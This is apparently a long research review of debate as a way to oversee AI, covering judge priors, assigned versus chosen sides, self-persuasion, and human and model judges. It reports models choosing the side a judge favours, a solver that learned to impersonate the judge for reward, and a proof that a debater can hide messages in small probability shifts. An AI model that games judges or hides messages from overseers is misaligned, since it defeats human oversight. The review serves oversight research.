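One programming problem was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program rejected inputs only when *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which is 5 for a three-node tree. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases, found no problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge recalculated it, tested the program with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and rejected the program.

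In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero. The actual program had no such rule, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection.

The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw later rebuttals. This fits what Arnesen and colleagues found with a much smaller model, so weak debaters can't be the only reason later rounds add little. Training might still make those rounds more useful.

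Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the results depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair, partly because the original instructions had made the judge too suspicious in consultancy. The experiment also can't measure truth advantage or debater skill the way a side swap does, because no model had to defend both a good and a bad solution to the same problem.

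### Correct answers to mathematics problems from bad reasoning

Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic because a program can check the answers. They also ran pilot debates on mathematics problems, where models often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could point out a real mistake in those steps and lead the judge to reject a correct answer, even though the judge was supposed to label only the final answer.

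The models might have memorized the answers to well-known problems, so the team collected olympiad problems released in the previous few months. The result was the same on the new problems. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate can't reliably supervise final answers in mathematics if a bad argument doesn't imply a bad answer. They suggest grading the steps separately, so that a critic can attack one step and the judge can decide on that step alone.

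Kenton and colleagues had largely avoided this difficulty in 2024 by the way they built their mathematics questions. For each GSM8K problem, a model wrote 32 short programs. One that produced the known answer became the correct option, and one that produced a different answer became the wrong option. The debaters argued over two complete programs, so a serious mistake in a program usually made its answer wrong. The 2026 DeepMind training experiment lacked this protection, so its critic may have made some correct answers look wrong by pointing out real gaps in the reasoning.

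A good argument can also fail because the judge makes a logical error. In the logic problems of PrOntoQA, the wrong option was the correct line of reasoning with its statements reversed, for example by changing "is" to "is not". Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates on these problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged, and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often found the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge did not use it.

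The difference between assigned and chosen answers also matters especially in mathematics. A debater assigned a faulty program can often see the fault and try to hide it. A solver defending its own wrong answer probably hasn't noticed the mistake, and a critic built from the same model may overlook it too. Catching this kind of mistake may take more mathematical skill, rather than the greater suspicion needed to catch deliberate deception.

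### Other things a free debater can do

The open roles in the 2024 study rest on the assumption that a model will argue for the answer it would give if asked. A model trained to persuade may instead pick whichever side is easier to defend. Suppose the judge is easier to convince of the correct answer on 80 of the 100 questions in the earlier example, and of the wrong answer on the other 20. A model that chooses only by ease will be right on 80 questions, although it could have answered 90 correctly. On at least 10 questions, it must be arguing against an answer it knows is right.

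Roger proposed testing this by training a consultant to be as convincing as possible while letting it choose its side, then checking whether it starts defending answers it believes are false. A stricter version would add a small reward for bad answers, to see whether the consultant stays honest even under slight pressure not to. An easier version, which needs no training, has the model write eight arguments for each answer and submit the one the judge finds most convincing. Roger notes that this is somewhat unrealistic because it gives the consultant perfect knowledge of what the judge will accept.

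The 2026 training experiment doesn't settle the question. The solver trained without a critic received more reward as its accuracy fell, but it had learned to impersonate the judge or a critic, so it may not have been choosing answers it knew to be wrong.

A free debater can also decline to argue, which changes which questions count toward its win rates. Suppose the model declines 20 of the 100 questions, including eight of the 10 it would have got wrong. It is then right on 78 of the remaining 80, and its wrong-side win rate depends on just two questions. Someone comparing it with a model that answers everything could easily mistake its caution for better arguing. A similar problem arises when a critic is free to agree with the proposer, because the solutions it disputes are not a random sample.

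Hedging is harder to deal with. An assigned debater has to defend a definite answer, whereas a free one can call an answer "probably" right or reinterpret the question to fit its answer. Reinterpretation can happen even when the two answers are fixed. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 misjudged debates on TruthfulQA, and in six of them the question was ambiguous and the debater on the wrong side won by reading it in a way that suited its answer. A debater with free choice could look for such readings before committing to an answer. A vague enough answer may be impossible to mark right or wrong, and then the truth advantage can't be calculated.

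### Choosing which true things to mention

Even a debater that makes no false claims has to decide which true ones to include. In September 2026, Holland and colleagues gave the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, while selecting evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict on safety, but also forms a view about who is to blame, a question nobody debated.

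Holland and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a search task. Boxes are divided into two equal groups, several boxes are marked, and a program must return any one of the marked boxes. In one situation, three-quarters of the marked boxes are in the left group, and in the other, three-quarters are in the right group. The program opens boxes at random until it finds a marked one. If it returns a box from the right group, someone who had thought the two situations equally likely should now think the second is three times as likely as the first. By searching one group more than the other, the program could make its answer suggest either situation and still be correct every time.

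Holland and colleagues' main results concern a formal version of debate. One debater works through a long computation and reports a probability at each step, while its opponent can challenge any report that looks wrong. The judge then checks only the challenged step and allows a small margin of error. The debater can therefore encode a hidden message by shifting each report slightly up or down. Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shifts have almost no effect on the debater's chance of winning, while the amount of information it passes on grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift. If the debater halves the shift, it needs about four times as many steps to send the same message.

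The guarantee on the debater's chance of winning covers only shifts of less than 1/2,400 in a reported probability. Each shift therefore carries little information, and sending much would take a very long debate. Holland and colleagues describe a countermeasure in which the opponent can challenge the average error over many recent steps. Checking 100 steps together can expose a steady shift about one-tenth the size of the smallest detectable by checking one step, but it requires more work from the judge. These results are mathematical and don't establish how often real models would behave this way.

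A debater told to argue that the bridge is unsafe can still choose its evidence. A debater that chooses its own answer has more freedom, because it also picks the conclusion. Swapping sides won't show what else the judge has come to believe, because win rates record only the verdict. An experimenter could measure these side effects by asking the judge related questions, such as who neglected the bridge, before and after the debate.

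### The case for assigning answers

Assigning sides has a great practical advantage because it produces enough wrong-side arguments to study. In the 2024 study's open roles, where the model chooses its own answer, the number of wrong choices available is the number of questions multiplied by the model's error rate.

| Type of task | Questions | Chosen answer correct | Wrong choices | Wrong-side consultancies when assigned |
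|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 384 | 88% | about 46 | 384 |
| No hidden text | 640 | 84% | about 102 | 640 |
| Images | 128 | 71% | about 37 | 128 |

With 46 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with under 3 points with 384 questions. Wrong choices become rarer as models improve, so a model that is right 98% of the time would need about 19,200 questions to produce 384 wrong choices, and the questions it got wrong would probably be unusual.

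Assigning sides also allows a fair comparison between models. If debaters chose their own answers, a strong model would argue the wrong side only on very hard questions, while a weak model would also do so on many easy ones. Their wrong-side win rates would then differ even if they were equally persuasive.

For AI safety, the most important reason to assign answers is that it provides a rough test of deception. In the earlier example, an honest model choosing freely never argues against its own answer, so its results don't measure how well it would lie. Assigning it the wrong answer creates about 45 cases in which it can identify the right answer but has to persuade the judge of the wrong one. A judge would face the same situation with a dishonest model.

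In an assigned-side debate, the experimenter picks the lies at random. A deceptive model could pick the ones most likely to succeed, so the assigned results aren't quite a worst case. Suppose the judge would accept a lie 70% of the time on 10 of the 90 questions the model knows, and 25% of the time on the other 80. An assigned experiment would report roughly the average, 30%, but if a model lied only on those 10, its lies would succeed 70% of the time. Models trained to be honest may also argue half-heartedly for answers they reject, which would make the assigned results look even more reassuring.

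Experimenters can get some of the benefits of both methods by having the model argue both sides of every question and also asking for its own answer. This takes only one extra reply per question and shows which arguments supported that answer and which opposed it. But one direct answer is a crude record of belief, since it may be the same whether the model is almost certain or only leaning one way.

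## Arguing against one's own belief on questions with no correct answer

A debater assigned a wrong answer usually has to argue against both the evidence and its own belief. Experiments on questions with known answers can hardly separate these two disadvantages. In 2025, Carro and colleagues removed the first by using moral and opinion questions with no correct answer, then compared how models performed when arguing for and against their own views.

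### Falsehood and lying

Carro and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia makes an honest mistake by saying so, but would be lying if they said it was Canberra. Not everyone accepts that a true statement can be a lie. One of the two papers that Carro and colleagues cite for their definition is John Turri's *Objective falsity is essential to lying*.

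| | The speaker believes it | The speaker disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Honest and right | Right, but insincere |
| False answer | Honest mistake | Ordinary lie |

An ordinary assigned-side experiment records only whether the assigned answer is true, so it mixes debates in which the model believes that answer with debates in which it doesn't. A capable model also believes the true answer most of the time. Suppose that arguing for the true answer adds 100 Elo points to a debater's rating, and that arguing for an answer it believes adds another 100. A model that would answer 90% of the questions correctly believes its assigned answer in 90% of its right-side debates and 10% of its wrong-side debates. Its measured truth advantage is then about 180 points, of which 80 come from belief. A model that would answer only 60% correctly has an advantage of about 120 points. The stronger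 model's advantage is larger only because its beliefs are true more often. This could explain some of the difference between strong and weak models in the 2024 tournament, though not the difference between versions of one model that wrote more or fewer drafts.

If being right is itself an advantage, debate should expose honest mistakes as well as lies. But if the advantage comes only from believing the side one argues, a model that is sincerely wrong will argue as well as one that is right.

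"Lying" is a slightly misleading word for any of these experiments, because the judge knows that each debater is there to defend a side.

### Finding out what the models believed

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions. Most were short moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Another 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They put each question five times to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had to take a clear stance in no more than 50 words, and the team treated each model's most common answer as its belief. The team then reworded the questions and dropped a question if any of the four models answered it inconsistently, which left 145.

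The models' answers were very stable. Their average inconsistency scores were between 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to about 1.10.

Many of the questions aren't very controversial. One asks whether a judge should take a large bribe, and another whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. These have no answer key, but nearly everyone would answer them the same way. Removing the questions on which a model wavered probably made the set even more one-sided.

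Every model then debated every other model on all 145 questions, with three turns each of about 200 words. In the simultaneous format, where both debaters write at once, each pair debated every question twice, swapping stances, and the judge read each debate in both orders, giving 3,480 verdicts. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model than any of the debaters. The team also ran consultancies and sequential debates, in which the second debater reads the first one's argument before replying.

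### Models chose the side they expected the judge to like

Before each sequential debate and each consultancy, one model chose which stance to defend. It also read a description of the judge, written by the researchers to clash with the model's own view. For example, if the model put duty first, the judge might be a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice.

When the instructions described the judge, the models often switched from their own view to the one they expected the judge to hold. They rarely switched without that description. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (*p* < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

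Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but the models had been told to convince the judge and win, and picking the easier side is a sensible way to do that. The result matters more for open roles, where Kenton and colleagues assumed that a model would defend the answer it gave when asked directly. In Carro and colleagues' debates, knowing something about the judge often led models to defend the other side.

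The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be analytical and objective, so it never took on the persona the debaters were writing for.

### The second speaker's advantage

In a three-round sequential debate, the second debater speaks last, so it can answer all three of its opponent's arguments, while the first can answer only two. Each pair of models had 290 sequential debates, so a fair format would give the second debater about 145 wins, with a standard error of 8.5. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more than that. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which paired the strongest debater with one of the two weakest.

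The cause could be the extra reply or the judge's bias toward the argument it read last. Researchers can test for this bias in a simultaneous debate by reversing the order of the two arguments within a round, but not in a sequential debate, where a reply would then come before the argument it answers.

Speaking second isn't an advantage in every format. *When Order Matters* (2026) had one strong and two weak models take turns discussing questions, with no separate judge, and used the majority's final answer. The strong model's influence was 21 percentage points higher when it spoke first than when it spoke last. An early speaker in such a group can shape what the others say, whereas two debaters with fixed sides can't change each other's positions.

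The sequential debates also lacked a reliable side swap. If the two models picked opposite stances, the rerun kept each model's stance and changed only who spoke first. The simultaneous debates are therefore better evidence about skill and belief. The same group's 2026 experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used only simultaneous debates because of this bias.

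### Debaters won more often with the side they believed

In the simultaneous debates, o3 had an overall rating of 110.7, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 12.9, GPT-4o at −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88.3. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their own view than when arguing against it. The same was true in the sequential debates. Claude Sonnet 4 was rated almost as high as o3 there when both argued for their own views, but it fell behind because it did much worse when arguing against its own view. Consultants also won more often when they argued for the stance they believed.

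Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may simply have agreed with the debaters. It tended to choose the same stance on a question whoever was defending it:

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the more popular stance | Share expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |
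| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |

Suppose a judge ignores the arguments and picks the stance it already favours 85% of the time. If the debaters share the judge's opinion on 90% of the questions, a debater defending its own view against one defending the opposite view will win 78% of the time. That is a lead of 220 Elo points without any better arguing. If they share the judge's opinion on only 70% of the questions, the lead is still 100 points.

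The four models seem to have agreed on many of the questions. Carro and colleagues could sort the scenarios by the moral principle that the models put first, and found, for instance, that the models always put obeying the law above keeping a promise. When all the debaters hold the same view, the debater defending that view always believes it and its opponent never does. The effect of belief on the verdicts then can't be separated from the effect of the judge's opinion, or of one stance being easier to defend.

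Questions on which the models disagree could isolate the effect of belief. Suppose o3 believes one stance and Claude Sonnet 4 believes the other. Both argue for o3's stance against a third model, and then both argue for Claude's. If o3 does 90 points better than Claude with the first stance and 10 points worse with the second, the difference of 100 points is the sum of what the two models gain from arguing for the stance they believe instead of the other one, or 50 points each on average. The judge's opinion cancels out because both models defend the same stance each time, and the difference in their general skill cancels out because it affects both comparisons equally.

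The imaginary judges are another complication, because debaters thought the judge was hostile when they argued for their own view and friendly when they argued against it. They may have worked harder to persuade the hostile judge, which would also make their arguments more persuasive to a neutral one.

### Better-rated arguments that lost

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model, compare individual arguments. Each comparison used two arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the stance it believed and one for the other. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which model had written them or what that model believed. Three comparisons per question for each of the four debaters made 1,740 comparisons for each criterion.

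GPT-5-chat more often judged the arguments against the writer's own belief to be clearer, more relevant to the topic and better supported by evidence than the arguments for it (*p* < 0.0001 on each criterion). It also judged them slightly more aggressive, picking them as the less attacking of the two in 46.4% of comparisons.

Carro and colleagues suggest an explanation from psychology, though they are unsure whether it applies to language models. Lying takes people more mental effort than telling the truth and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, whose length and detail readers may mistake for quality. The word limit, however, left little room for longer stories.

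A simpler explanation is that the two tests measured different things. GPT-5-chat rated how well an argument was made, but the debate judge had to decide which stance was right. If most of the models' own views were also the conventional ones, then arguing against them meant defending something like taking a bribe. A debater needs more evidence and more attacks on the opposing case to make that sound reasonable, and it can do this well and still lose. For example, if the judge's opinion gives the conventional side a lead of 220 points and better arguments reduce that lead by 50, the conventional side still wins 73% of the time.

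Presentation affects verdicts, at least with human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rewrote one side's arguments in debates about detective stories by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies, or by repeating early information to anchor the reader. These changes moved the verdicts of 369 people towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, which is too small a shift to overcome a strong opinion about the answer.

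Using different judges could also matter, because Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the verdicts, GPT-5-chat gave the quality ratings, and the two may favor different kinds of writing. GPT-5-chat also rated single arguments without seeing the replies, so it could give a good rating to a clear argument that the opponent went on to refute. Having one model do both jobs would remove any difference in preference. It would also help to collect arguments for the unconventional stance from a model that believes it. If those arguments earned equally high ratings, the cause would be the stance and not the writer's disbelief.

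### Does a consistent answer show a belief?

All of this assumes that a model believes what it says when asked. Carro and colleagues admit that their method of measuring belief is relatively weak. A model that gives the same answer five times has a stable answer, but a model trained to give respectable answers would be just as stable on the question about the bribe. Forbidding neutral answers can also make a model take a side when it would otherwise have weighed both. Carro and colleagues discuss a stricter standard, under which a belief is deep only if the model keeps defending it under pressure. The models that switched to the judge's side would fail that test, although they had been told to persuade.

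Researchers can also check whether a model acts on what it says. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, had pairs of models debate these questions, then asked again. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or action implied a position.

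| Model | Stated position changed after debate | Behaviour changed after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4, one of the four debaters that Carro and colleagues used, changed its behaviour considerably more often than its stated position. Its answer to a direct question therefore does not fully predict what it will do.

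Debate doesn't always have such large effects. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), between 92.2% and 96.6% of final answers matched the initial ones. Forcing one participant to disagree raised the share of recipients that changed their answer only from 6.4% to 7.7%. Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models from different companies often disagree and told each model to convince the other, which probably made changes more likely. In either case, an answer collected before the debate is a safer guide to what the model tends to say than to the position it holds by the third round.

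### People start to believe the side they are given

Psychologists have found in laboratories since the 1950s that assigning speakers a side can change their beliefs. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested this at four international debating competitions, which assign sides at random and give debaters 15 minutes to prepare. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions, including one on whether to regret the European Union's freedom of movement.

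The researchers surveyed the debaters after the preparation time and again after the debate, and paid them for accurate answers. Some questions were about facts that would be convenient for one side, such as whether more than 35% of British people in a survey saw the Schengen Area as a net disadvantage. Others were about how likely the same side was to win in the other rooms. Leaving out the debaters' own room separates confidence in the case from confidence in their own speaking.

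Before anyone had spoken, debaters on opposite sides already differed by about 7 percentage points in their factual beliefs and 6 in their estimates of the chance of winning. Hearing the other side for an hour didn't clearly change either gap, and most of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day. More experienced debaters had about half the gap in factual beliefs but the same gap in confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference.

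Part of the cause is that debaters prepare their own side more thoroughly. They came up with almost one more argument for their side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for about 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence.

In a faint parallel to the result with language models, human debaters whose earlier beliefs suited their assigned side got slightly higher marks from the adjudicators. The evidence is weak, with *p* just under 0.10, and adjudicators may have favoured views they shared.

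For an experimenter, the shift is fairly small. A 7-point gap means each side moved by about 3.5 points, so someone who gave a claim a 30% chance of being true would give it 33% or 34% while arguing for it. Sorting people by their prior beliefs would still put most of them in the right group. Swapping sides is harder with people, because someone who defends one side today may still lean towards it when defending the other tomorrow. Starting half of them on each side lets these effects cancel.

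### Do models persuade themselves?

A similar but much larger shift appears in GPT-4o. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. They told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge, but the average ratings after the two kinds of essay still differed by about two standard deviations. In a second experiment, the gap was 1.8 standard deviations when the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay and 2.3 when they said it could choose but hinted at which one they needed.

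Lehr and colleagues see a likeness to the human need for consistency. Cummins and colleagues reject this in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They report that GPT-4o's ratings followed an essay's content whether or not the model had written it. On this view, the model just continues in the tone of the text it is given. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that new data contradict this evidence.

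Assigned debaters also become more confident of winning as a debate goes on. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, asked ten models to bet privately on their own victory during debates about policy. Their average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speech to 83% after the last. Even when a model faced a copy of itself and knew that its chance was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50% to 57%. But a model can expect to win without believing its side is right, so this isn't direct evidence of self-persuasion.

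Whichever explanation is correct, a model asked for its view at the end of a debate answers with its own speeches in front of it, so an experimenter who wants to know its usual view should ask in a new conversation. Comparing answers from both conversations would show how far the debate had moved the model's view. Side swaps are also easier with models than with people, because a model that starts the second debate in a new conversation has no memory of having argued the other side.

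## Judges who already lean towards an answer

Hiding the story from the judge, as Michael and colleagues did, keeps most judges close to 50% confidence in each answer before a debate begins. But judges already have opinions on questions about science or health. If those opinions tend to be correct, the debater on the right side wins some debates because the judge already favored its answer, and the measured truth advantage includes those wins.

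### Adding the prior to the model

To add the judge's prior to the two-term model of skill gap *S* and truth advantage *T*, let *P* be the judge's log-odds for the correct answer before reading anything, in Elo points, and let *T* stand only for what being right adds during the debate:

- A's log-odds when A is right = *S* + *T* + *P*
- A's log-odds when A is wrong = *S* − *T* − *P*

*P* is negative if the judge leans towards the wrong answer. Since *T* and *P* always appear with the same sign, a side swap measures only their sum. To separate them, the experimenter has to ask the judge for an answer both before and after the debate.

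Suppose being right adds 100 points during the debate, and three judges read the same self-play debates, in which *S* is zero.

| Judge | Chance of choosing the correct answer beforehand | *P* | *T* + *P* | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the correct answer | 64% | 100 | 200 | 76% |
| Undecided | 50% | 0 | 100 | 64% |
| Leans towards the wrong answer | 36% | −100 | 0 | 50% |

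Someone who looked only at the final verdicts would report a truth advantage of 200 points with the first judge and none with the third, although the arguments were identical. Those two judges' average accuracy is 63%, close to the undecided judge's 64%, so it helps to use equal numbers of each kind.

A judge's accuracy before the debate only partly describes its prior. A judge that is right on half the questions may be undecided about all of them and easy to persuade, or it may be certain of every answer, including the wrong ones, and almost impossible to persuade. Counting how many judges change their answers, and in which direction, helps to distinguish the two cases.

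### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an experiment in enough detail to estimate all three terms. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over 121 claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judges were 68 people in the United States. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. They called each claim true or false before and after reading three rounds of a consultancy or debate, during which they could ask questions. In the consultancies, GPT-4o defended a randomly chosen side.

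The table shows how often the judge finally sided with the consultant.

| | Consultant defended the correct answer | Consultant defended the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge began right | 121 of 135 (90%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |
| Judge began wrong | 62 of 83 (75%) | 73 of 90 (81%) |

A consultant arguing for the wrong answer won more often with judges who already favoured that answer than a consultant arguing for the correct answer did with judges who favoured the wrong one. In Elo points, the estimated effects are about 205 for the consultant's skill, 76 for the truth advantage and 109 for agreeing with the judge's first answer. Each estimate has a standard error of about 21 points if the sessions were independent. The three estimates reproduce all four win rates to within about two percentage points.

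Ignoring the first answers would give a truth advantage of 99 points instead of 76. Roughly a quarter of the apparent advantage therefore came from the judges' first answers, which were right in 61% of the consultancies. Judges who began wrong were probably dealing with more misleading claims, so the 109 points don't measure stubbornness alone.

People who accepted the consensus gave up a correct first answer 61% of the time when a consultant argued against it, compared with 39% for the sceptics.

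Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. But the consultancies came first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Practice and selection could account for part of the ten-point difference in final accuracy. The chosen judges began with almost the same accuracy, so they weren't much better informed, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

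The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only on model judges. Of the 184 climate claims, 146 were true, so a judge that accepted every claim would have been right 79% of the time. Comparing the two topics therefore can't isolate the effect of the consultant's role. If consultants argued for assigned answers about COVID-19 and for their own preferred answers about the climate, the topic or the judges' priors could explain a difference in accuracy as easily as the freedom to choose could. Testing the effect of free choice requires both kinds of consultant to argue about the same claims.

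### Counting changes of mind in both directions

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports an experiment that balanced the judges' beliefs from the start. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten topics that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Each topic also had a general true statement and a general false one. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when in fact it banned such flights.

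The researchers recruited similar numbers of people with true general beliefs and people with false ones. Each person answered one specific question, read a debate or took part in a consultancy on it, and answered again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the arguments, in three turns of up to 100 words each. It had to argue consistently with the general statement behind its assigned side. The researchers feared that without this rule, two models trained to be truthful might say the same thing in different words.

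They then ran the experiment with model judges. The table gives the results for people and for two of the models.

| Judge and format | Accuracy before | Gave up a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 79% |
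| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84% | 22 of 162 (14%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) | 90% |

Debate made people significantly more accurate (*p* = 0.028). If the 23 people who changed their answers had done so at random, nine or ten would have moved from right to wrong, but only four did. In the consultancies, changes in the two directions almost cancelled out. Consultancy nevertheless raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

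Debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of wrong answers. The clearest difference was in how many people gave up a correct answer, 11% after a debate and 44% after a consultancy. Similarly, in the COVID-19 experiment, judges who accepted the consensus switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of their debates and 22.9% of their consultancies. An opponent seems most useful for protecting judges who are already right.

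Different starting points explain part of the contrast between people and models. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up correct answers about as rarely as people did, and it corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than it lost of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell from 85% to 79% because it started with 162 right answers and only 28 wrong ones, though the fall could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). If people had started at 85% and changed their answers at the same rates as in the experiment, their accuracy would have dropped to about 81%. If Claude Sonnet 4 had started at 41%, its accuracy would have risen to about 47%. These estimates are rough, since the rates would probably change with the difficulty of the questions. GPT-5.2's result also shows that a judge can start at 85% and still improve.

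### Giving model judges a false belief

Since the models knew most of the answers, the researchers had to create judges that started out wrong. They did this by adding a general belief, either true or false, to the judge's instructions.

| Judge and format | Accuracy with a true belief, before and after | Accuracy with a false belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91%, 93% | 13%, 8% |
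| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92%, 75% | 11%, 21% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86%, 99% | 17%, 6% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 90%, 95% | 18%, 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97%, 100% | 4%, 20% |

With Claude Sonnet 4, the average accuracy over both beliefs barely changed in either format because the changes for the two beliefs roughly cancelled out. Consultancy moved accuracy towards 50% for both beliefs, as expected of a judge that defers to its only adviser. Debate seemed to push the judge further towards the belief it already had, although these shifts were small enough to be chance. The same pattern was clear in GPT-5.2. A debate always contains arguments for the judge's existing view, and a biased judge may pick those out. But debate made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate with either belief, so it doesn't always entrench a false one.

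The judge had instructions to answer from the given perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate provided strong enough reasons. This makes all of these results harder to interpret, because a judge that kept a wrong answer may have been playing its assigned role rather than misjudging the arguments.

A judge's preference for the argument in one position can be even stronger than a prior belief. With no added belief, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. By the side-swap calculation, coming first was worth about 166 Elo points, and everything that favoured the correct answer was worth about 113.

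Adding judges doesn't help much if they share the same bias. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with mixed beliefs, judges discussed the debate before answering again. Outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and adopted a correct one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time. Those judges were also given different personal backgrounds in their instructions, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

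### Starting leans that depend on the wording

A model's lean can also come from a claim's wording. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, measured this with 31,824 queries to Llama 3.1 8B. Each query contained a claim about the climate and a random mix of messages for the correct and the wrong side. As in the three-term model, Llama's log-odds of answering correctly were close to a sum, here of a starting lean and an amount for each message. Each message counted for less as the number of messages grew.

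When Fukushima reworded claims to assert the opposite, the lean followed what the claim asserted, regardless of whether it was true. A 70-billion-parameter model showed no detectable bias of this kind. With a smaller judge, a set of mostly true or mostly false claims could make such a bias look like knowledge or ignorance. Including both an affirmative and a negated form of each claim would help cancel the bias.

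The lean also depended on the rest of the prompt. Fukushima selected 17 claims on which the model was nearly undecided, with a 40% to 60% chance of answering correctly. When the prompt also included a persona and other agents' messages, the leans on those claims spread over a range of about 600 Elo points. A prior measured with a bare question may therefore differ from the model's prior during the debate.

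Fukushima also reanalysed public records of discussions among copies of four other models. Messages for the correct answer influenced the models about as much as messages for the wrong one, and the imbalance between the answers came from the models' starting leans. In the terms used here, *T* was close to zero, and the advantage of the correct answer was nearly all *P*. The agents were stating their own views, though, and arguments by assigned debaters may work differently.

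### A plain truth against a forceful falsehood

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested whether a forceful style can beat a correct answer. One copy of a model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral language. Another copy argued for a false answer with as much confidence and emotion as possible, and without admitting any doubt. Neither replied to the other. A third copy read both answers in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Agarwal and Khanna ran this test with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and ten word limits from 30 to 300.

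They call the share of questions on which the judge chooses the false answer the persuasion override rate. Their new measure, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate, counts confident mistakes more heavily:

weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

The confidence in each verdict is the product of two numbers. The first is the judge's own rating, rescaled so that 4 out of 5 becomes 0.8. The second is the larger of the probabilities that the model assigns to "Answer A" and "Answer B" as its verdict, divided by the sum of the two. If the rating is 4 and the second number is 0.92, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

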